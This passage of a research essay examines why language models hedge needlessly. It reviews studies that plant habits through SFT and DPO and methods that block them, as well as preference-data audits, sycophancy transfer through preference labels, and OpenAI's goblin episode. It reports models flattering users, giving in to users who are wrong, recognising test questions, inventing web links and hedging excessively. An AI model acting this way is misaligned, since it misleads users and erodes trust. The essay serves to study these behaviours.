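The researchers had to plant these habits in the SFT answers as well as in the preference pairs, because preference training multiplies the odds of behaviour the model already shows and they used a high penalty weight ($\beta = 2$). Suppose the pairs favoured hedged answers 99% of the time. In theory, training would then multiply the odds of hedging by $\sqrt{99}$, or about 10. A model that hedged 20% of its answers would rise to 71%, but one that hedged 1% would rise to only 9%. The alternative was a lower $\beta$ and a higher learning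 rate, which made the model worse at other tasks.

A judge model rated each answer from 0 (habit absent) to 2 (clearly present) and quoted the words that showed the habit. A score of 1 or more counted as showing it. The judge was GPT-4.1 according to the main text but GPT-4.1 mini according to the appendix. GPT-4.1 mini also wrote the training pairs. This scoring works well for goblins, but it would count a single warranted "probably" as hedging.

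The models learned the planted habits. The model trained on goblins mentioned them in half of its answers to a set of reasoning tests. The model trained on conflict avoidance was asked for a table comparing two baseball players' careers. Although the user hadn't asked for a ranking, it opened by calling it "arguably challenging" to rank one player above the other and left the decision to the user.

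The researchers also printed two answers from a model trained to hedge excessively. When asked for a story in the style of the novelist Don DeLillo, it offered "a tentative, arguably initial draft" and added that experts disagree about the markers of his style. The researchers did not report how often the model hedged and left hedging out of their main results, so the measured evidence is about conflict avoidance.

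The same recipe could also make the model overconfident. When asked how polar bears stay warm, the overconfident version called them "without question the most perfectly adapted mammals" for the Arctic cold. So SFT and DPO can make a model express more doubt or more certainty, depending on the data.

### Stopping the model from learning it

The researchers then repeated the preference training with four ways to block the habit.

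- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to show the habit during training. The model can then attribute the hedges to the instruction, which the researchers remove afterwards.
- Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards the habit during training, so that its weights have less need to change.
- Token filtering leaves the words that show the habit out of the training.
- Reward shaping makes a pair count for less when the habit already explains why one answer won.

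Reward shaping adds a term to the DPO loss for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\Delta + \lambda(s^+ - s^-)\bigr)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the increase in the chosen answer's log-probability since training began, minus the increase in the rejected answer's. The scores $s^+$ and $s^-$ measure how strongly the chosen and rejected answers show the habit, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The pair's influence on the model is proportional to $1-\sigma(\cdot)$. At the start of training $\Delta$ is 0, so this factor is 0.5 for an uncorrected pair. If $\lambda$ is 4 and the chosen answer scores 1 higher for hedging, the factor is 0.018, about 28 times smaller.

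All four methods substantially reduced the planted habits, but token filtering was less reliable for broad habits, such as conflict avoidance, than for mentions of goblins. A filter can find the word "goblin", while conflict avoidance can be spread across a whole answer. Needless hedging is probably closer to conflict avoidance in this respect.

One sample answer shows a risk of removing hedges. A user asked for a legal case in which somebody falsified the testimony of more than 200 doctors to get marijuana banned. The model trained to hedge suggested a 1944 report on cannabis, with a qualification in nearly every clause. The model trained with reward shaping confidently named "United States v. Dudley and Stephens", but the real Dudley and Stephens was an English murder case about shipwrecked sailors. One example can't show how often this happens, but the hedges were useful here.

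These experiments are strong evidence that training data can cause hedging-like habits, but much weaker evidence about why ordinary models have them. The researchers chose examples that showed each habit clearly and always marked the answer with the habit as the preferred one. A company's ordinary data may contain no such examples, or may contain just as many in which the plainer answer is preferred.

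### Auditing ordinary preference data

Bhalla and colleagues also examined Dolci's unaltered preference pairs to predict what a model would learn from them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject or style. They grouped features that tend to occur together, then measured whether each group was more common in chosen or rejected answers.

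For one pair of answers and a group of features $R$, the score is

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g\in R}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_g > 0.01]-\mathbf{1}[r_g > 0.01]\Bigr)$$

where $c_g$ and $r_g$ are the shares of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers on which feature $g$ is active. Each bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Suppose a group of 20 features responds to hedging. If six of them pass the 1% threshold in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one, the pair scores $(6-2)/20 = 0.2$. If such scores were mostly positive, training on the pairs should increase hedging.

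The researchers tested such predictions by training the model and comparing its answers before and after DPO. A straight line fitted to the predicted and observed changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version of the audit, which looked for effects tied to particular kinds of question, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. The test questions also came from Dolci, so the predictions might be less accurate for other questions.

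The researchers report that DPO taught the model to flatter people who asked about physics, to recognise which test a question came from, and to invent web links. In answers to 100 questions on sensitive topics, invented links rose from 37 to 412. The researchers don't name hedging among the behaviours.

Dolci may still affect hedging. The researchers described only their most striking results, and their ranking compares each part of the data with the rest, so it would miss a preference for hedges that was equally strong in every part. To check for an effect, they would need to find the hedging features and average their scores across the whole collection.

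The results on refusals are more relevant, and they are evidence against the idea that preference training generally makes models cautious. The researchers compared four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, before and after DPO. After DPO, the models complied with 98–100% of harmless requests, up from 88–90%, but they also gave harmful answers more often. In one printed example, the model refused an unsafe request after SFT but mostly followed it after DPO, with disclaimers. If that were common, refusals could fall while caveats rose, but the researchers didn't count disclaimers.

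The audit also shows why deleting the clearest examples of a habit may not remove it. After the researchers removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained web links, the model still invented 354 links, compared with 412 without the filter. Removing examples of a recurring kind of crude fan fiction had almost no effect. The researchers found many more such stories in the SFT data, and suggest that other preference pairs amplified what the model had learned there.

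Stylistic habits were also hard to separate. When the researchers tried to stop the model from learning one kind of formatting, such as bold type, its use of emojis, tables and em dashes often fell too. If hedges are part of a broader "careful" style, a method aimed at hedges might also remove useful detail.

### Following agreement through the stages of training

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured sycophantic agreement in the versions of OLMo 3 7B that its developers saved after each stage of training. Sycophantic agreement here means abandoning a right answer because the user objects.

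One study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. A simulated user then challenged the answer in one of 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through the final stage of reinforcement learning.

Nothing in the preference data looked likely to cause this. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact. In those 11, the user was usually asking for something the model had missed, and both the chosen and the rejected answers complied.

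The cause seems to have been the models that wrote the answers. For about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When the researchers trained OLMo on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers were always the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same texts, so the labels must have caused the difference.

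The researchers also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The student's rate of giving in rose with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ ($R^2 = 0.76$), where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates of the teachers that wrote the chosen and rejected answers. Training on the chosen answers alone, with SFT, raised the student's rate less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that compare good and bad answers raised it at least as much as DPO.

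The same thing could happen with hedging. Suppose one teacher hedges in 20% of its answers and writes all the chosen ones, while another hedges in 10% and writes all the rejected ones. Among pairs with just one hedged answer, the share in which that answer wins is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9 + 0.8\times 0.1} \approx 69\%$$

The effect on training would be the same as if judges had preferred hedges 69% of the time, although nobody had judged anything and neither teacher hedged very often. This would be a training artefact in the strict sense, and it would be hard to find by reading the data because each hedge might look reasonable.

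Whether preference training has this effect depends on the data. The rate of giving in fell slightly after DPO in the official version of Tülu 3 8B, another open model. The rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced the preference answers with ones from the two Qwen models.

The study measured agreement, so its numbers aren't rates of hedging. They also don't support Horn's guess about quibbling, since OLMo became more likely to agree with users who were wrong. The closest comparisons for hedging are Zhou and colleagues' work on GPT-3 models and Liu and colleagues' work on Tülu 3 8B, and neither separated settled questions from contested ones.

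### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd verbal habit in the company's commercial models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit grew gradually, with no drop in test scores or jump in training measurements, and was obvious by GPT-5.5.

ChatGPT's habit of using creature metaphors came from an optional personality called "Nerdy", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). Training had rewarded these metaphors when that personality was on. The habit then spread to answers given with the personality off, and became more common when OpenAI used some of those answers for further training. OpenAI eventually added an instruction not to mention such creatures.

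This fits the definition of a training artefact well, since nobody wanted ordinary answers to contain goblins. Rewards and imitation also worked together here, because the model's rewarded answers became examples for it to copy. The account comes from the company itself, which has data that outsiders can't check.

Needless hedging could have arisen in a similar way, but it would be harder to trace. "Goblin" is rare in ordinary answers, so a sudden increase is easy to notice, and OpenAI could compare answers with the personality on and off. "Perhaps" is common and often appropriate, and it may have become more frequent for several reasons at once. Horn's "a weaker version of it is plausible" is more distinctive, so a developer could search its training answers and rewards for phrases like it.

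### What each account predicts

Researchers still need an experiment that varies the possible causes of hedging one at a time in the same model. OLMo 3 would be a good choice because its training data and saved versions are available. The main measure would be how often the model needlessly hedges on questions it reliably answers correctly. Researchers should measure disclaimers and needless distinctions separately.

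The table gives the prediction of each account if that account were the only cause.

| Account | Give a base model plain example answers in its prompt | Test the model after each stage | Remove needless hedges from SFT answers | Swap preference labels on minimal pairs | Change the prompt or length, with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | It hedges little, like the examples | Hedging rises after SFT | Hedging falls sharply | The original labels add little | Hedging follows the style of the prompt |
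| Rewards for looking careful | It hedges little | Hedging rises after preference training | Hedging falls, then partly returns in preference training | The original labels raise hedging and swapped labels lower it | The rate per 100 words changes little |
| Requested caution | It adds few disclaimers | Hedging rises when developers introduce their rules, mostly on the topics covered | Hedging falls on those topics, unless graders also enforce the rules | The original labels raise hedging only if raters followed the rules | Hedging falls if the prompt lifts the rules |
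| Generation | It already corrects itself needlessly | Hedging changes with answer length or reasoning | Little changes | The original labels add little | Hedging falls if the model can revise its draft |
| Real uncertainty | It hedges where it is likely to be wrong | Hedging falls as accuracy improves | Little changes on settled questions | The original labels add little on settled questions | Hedging changes only if the prompt changes what the model knows |

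The test of the base model needs examples that are about unrelated subjects and contain no hedges, since the model would probably copy any hedges in them, whatever causes the habit in chat models. If the base model still made needless corrections, that would favour the generation account, because it has had no preference training.

Testing after each training stage is the part that takes the least compute, since it needs no new training. It would show when hedging rises but not why. For instance, a rise after SFT could come from copied habits or from examples that a developer wrote to teach its rules.

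If an editor removing hedges from SFT answers changes "the drug probably helps" to "the drug helps" when the evidence is weak, the model learns to overstate. Editors should therefore remove a hedge only where the claim is settled. A second set of answers should receive the same number of neutral edits, so that the editing itself doesn't explain the result. Editors should also leave some hedges in, because Bhalla and colleagues' experience suggests that preference training can't amplify a habit the model almost never shows.

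Swapping labels can mislead in a different way. A model trained on pairs in which hedged answers always win will hedge more under any of the five accounts, so this result wouldn't show whether ordinary raters' labels have the same effect. To test that, researchers could train three copies of the SFT model on the same minimal pairs, one with the raters' labels, one with those labels swapped, and one with random labels. If the copy with the raters' labels hedged more than the copy with random labels, the raters' choices would be a cause of the hedging.

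They would have to count hedges in new answers as well as check how the model ranks the pairs, because the rankings alone would have been misleading for Boggia's DPO adapter.

Requested caution and rewards for looking careful are the hardest accounts to separate, because raters often work from a developer's rules. Two groups of raters could label the same pairs of answers, one group with the rules and one without. The hedging would be requested caution if only the group with the rules preferred hedged answers, but if both groups did, raters would have a preference for hedging that doesn't depend on the rules.

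Blank and colleagues' results suggest that hedging could grow even if no rater prefers it, so the teachers that write the preference answers should be tested separately. Researchers could give the same questions to two teachers that are equally accurate but hedge at different rates, then swap which one writes the chosen answers.

Changing the prompt can help test the generation account, though it can't identify the training stage that formed the habit. If letting the model silently revise its draft removed most needless corrections, left-to-right writing would be a likely cause, provided the model was asked to revise without any mention of hedging.

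Several accounts are probably true at once, which would give mixed results. Suppose needless hedging is rare in the base model, rises a little after SFT and rises much more after DPO, and that removing hedges from the SFT answers halves the final rate. The most likely explanation would be that the model copied the habit from the SFT answers and preference training then amplified it.

### A worked comparison

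The following numbers are invented. Suppose researchers test a model after SFT and again after DPO, on settled and contested questions.

| Questions | Hedged answers after SFT | Hedged answers after DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| Contested | 50% | 55% | +5 points |

Hedging rose by 15 points more on settled questions than on contested ones. The new hedges therefore appeared mostly where they weren't needed, and hedging became a worse guide to which questions are contested. If a user asked equal numbers of both kinds, the share of hedges that fell on settled questions would rise from 17% to 35%.

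The pattern is also evidence against a simple, equal preference for hedges on every question. In the formula for preference training, such a preference multiplies the odds of hedging by the same amount on every question. The rise from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 3.9. The same multiplier would raise hedging on contested questions from 50% to 79%, but it rose only 5 points, so the training must have affected the two kinds of question differently.

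The difference might still be partly due to chance. With 200 questions of each kind and independent answers, the 95% interval for the 15-point difference would run from about 3 to 27 points, or from about 9 to 21 with 1,000 of each. Asking the same questions at both stages could narrow these intervals.

Longer answers could also produce some of the rise. For length alone to explain the results, the earlier formula for hedges at a steady rate per word implies that answers to settled questions would have to become

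$$\frac{\ln(1-0.30)}{\ln(1-0.10)} \approx 3.4$$

times as long, while answers to contested questions would need to be only 1.15 times as long. If the researchers found that settled answers had grown from 60 words to about 200, the habit would be one of writing more, and hedges per 100 words wouldn't have changed at all.

Even if length didn't explain the 15 points, we couldn't tell from them which part of DPO was responsible. Raters might have preferred hedges on settled questions, or the teacher that wrote the chosen answers might have hedged more on those questions. The developers might have told raters to favour caution on subjects that happened to include most of the settled questions. The copies trained on coin-toss labels and the raters without rules would help separate these explanations.

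The comparison also would not explain why the model already hedged on 10% of settled questions after SFT. Those hedges came from training before DPO or from the way the model generates text. If accuracy on the settled questions had fallen during DPO, some of the new hedges might have reflected real uncertainty.

### Controls

Researchers should control for length both by reporting hedges per 100 words alongside the share of answers with a hedge, and by asking for answers of a fixed length. A fixed length may itself increase hedging, because a model that must write 200 words about the capital of Australia may add qualifications to reach the word count.

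A study of hedging needs to check the accuracy of every version of the model. It could use only questions that all the versions answer correctly, as Blank and colleagues did with their models. It would be safer to sample 20 answers to each question from every version and keep only the questions with no wrong answers, although this limits the results to fairly easy questions.

Topic matters because developers ask for more caution about some subjects. If most of the settled questions were about medicine and most of the contested ones about history, a rule about medical answers could produce the whole 15-point difference. The researchers should pair each settled question with a contested one on the same subject, such as "Do antibiotics cure a cold?" with "Does zinc shorten a cold?" They should also include subjects that no safety rule is likely to cover, like chess openings.

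People should judge whether a distinction matters, because a judge model may have the same tendency to over-distinguish. In the removal test described earlier, one group of readers could see the original answer while another sees the answer with the distinction removed. Both groups need the question's context, but they shouldn't know which training stage an answer came from.

To test Horn's complaint, the prompts should include users' claims as well as questions. Some claims should be true as stated, some false, and some false only when read literally. Offering a weaker version of a false claim may help the user, but a model that weakens true claims just as often has the habit Horn describes.

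Finally, researchers should repeat each training run with the data in a different order, because a single model might hedge more after DPO by chance. A model with planted hedging, like the one Bhalla and colleagues made, would be a useful check on the measurements. If readers and word counts couldn't distinguish it from an ordinary model, they would be unlikely to detect a subtler habit.
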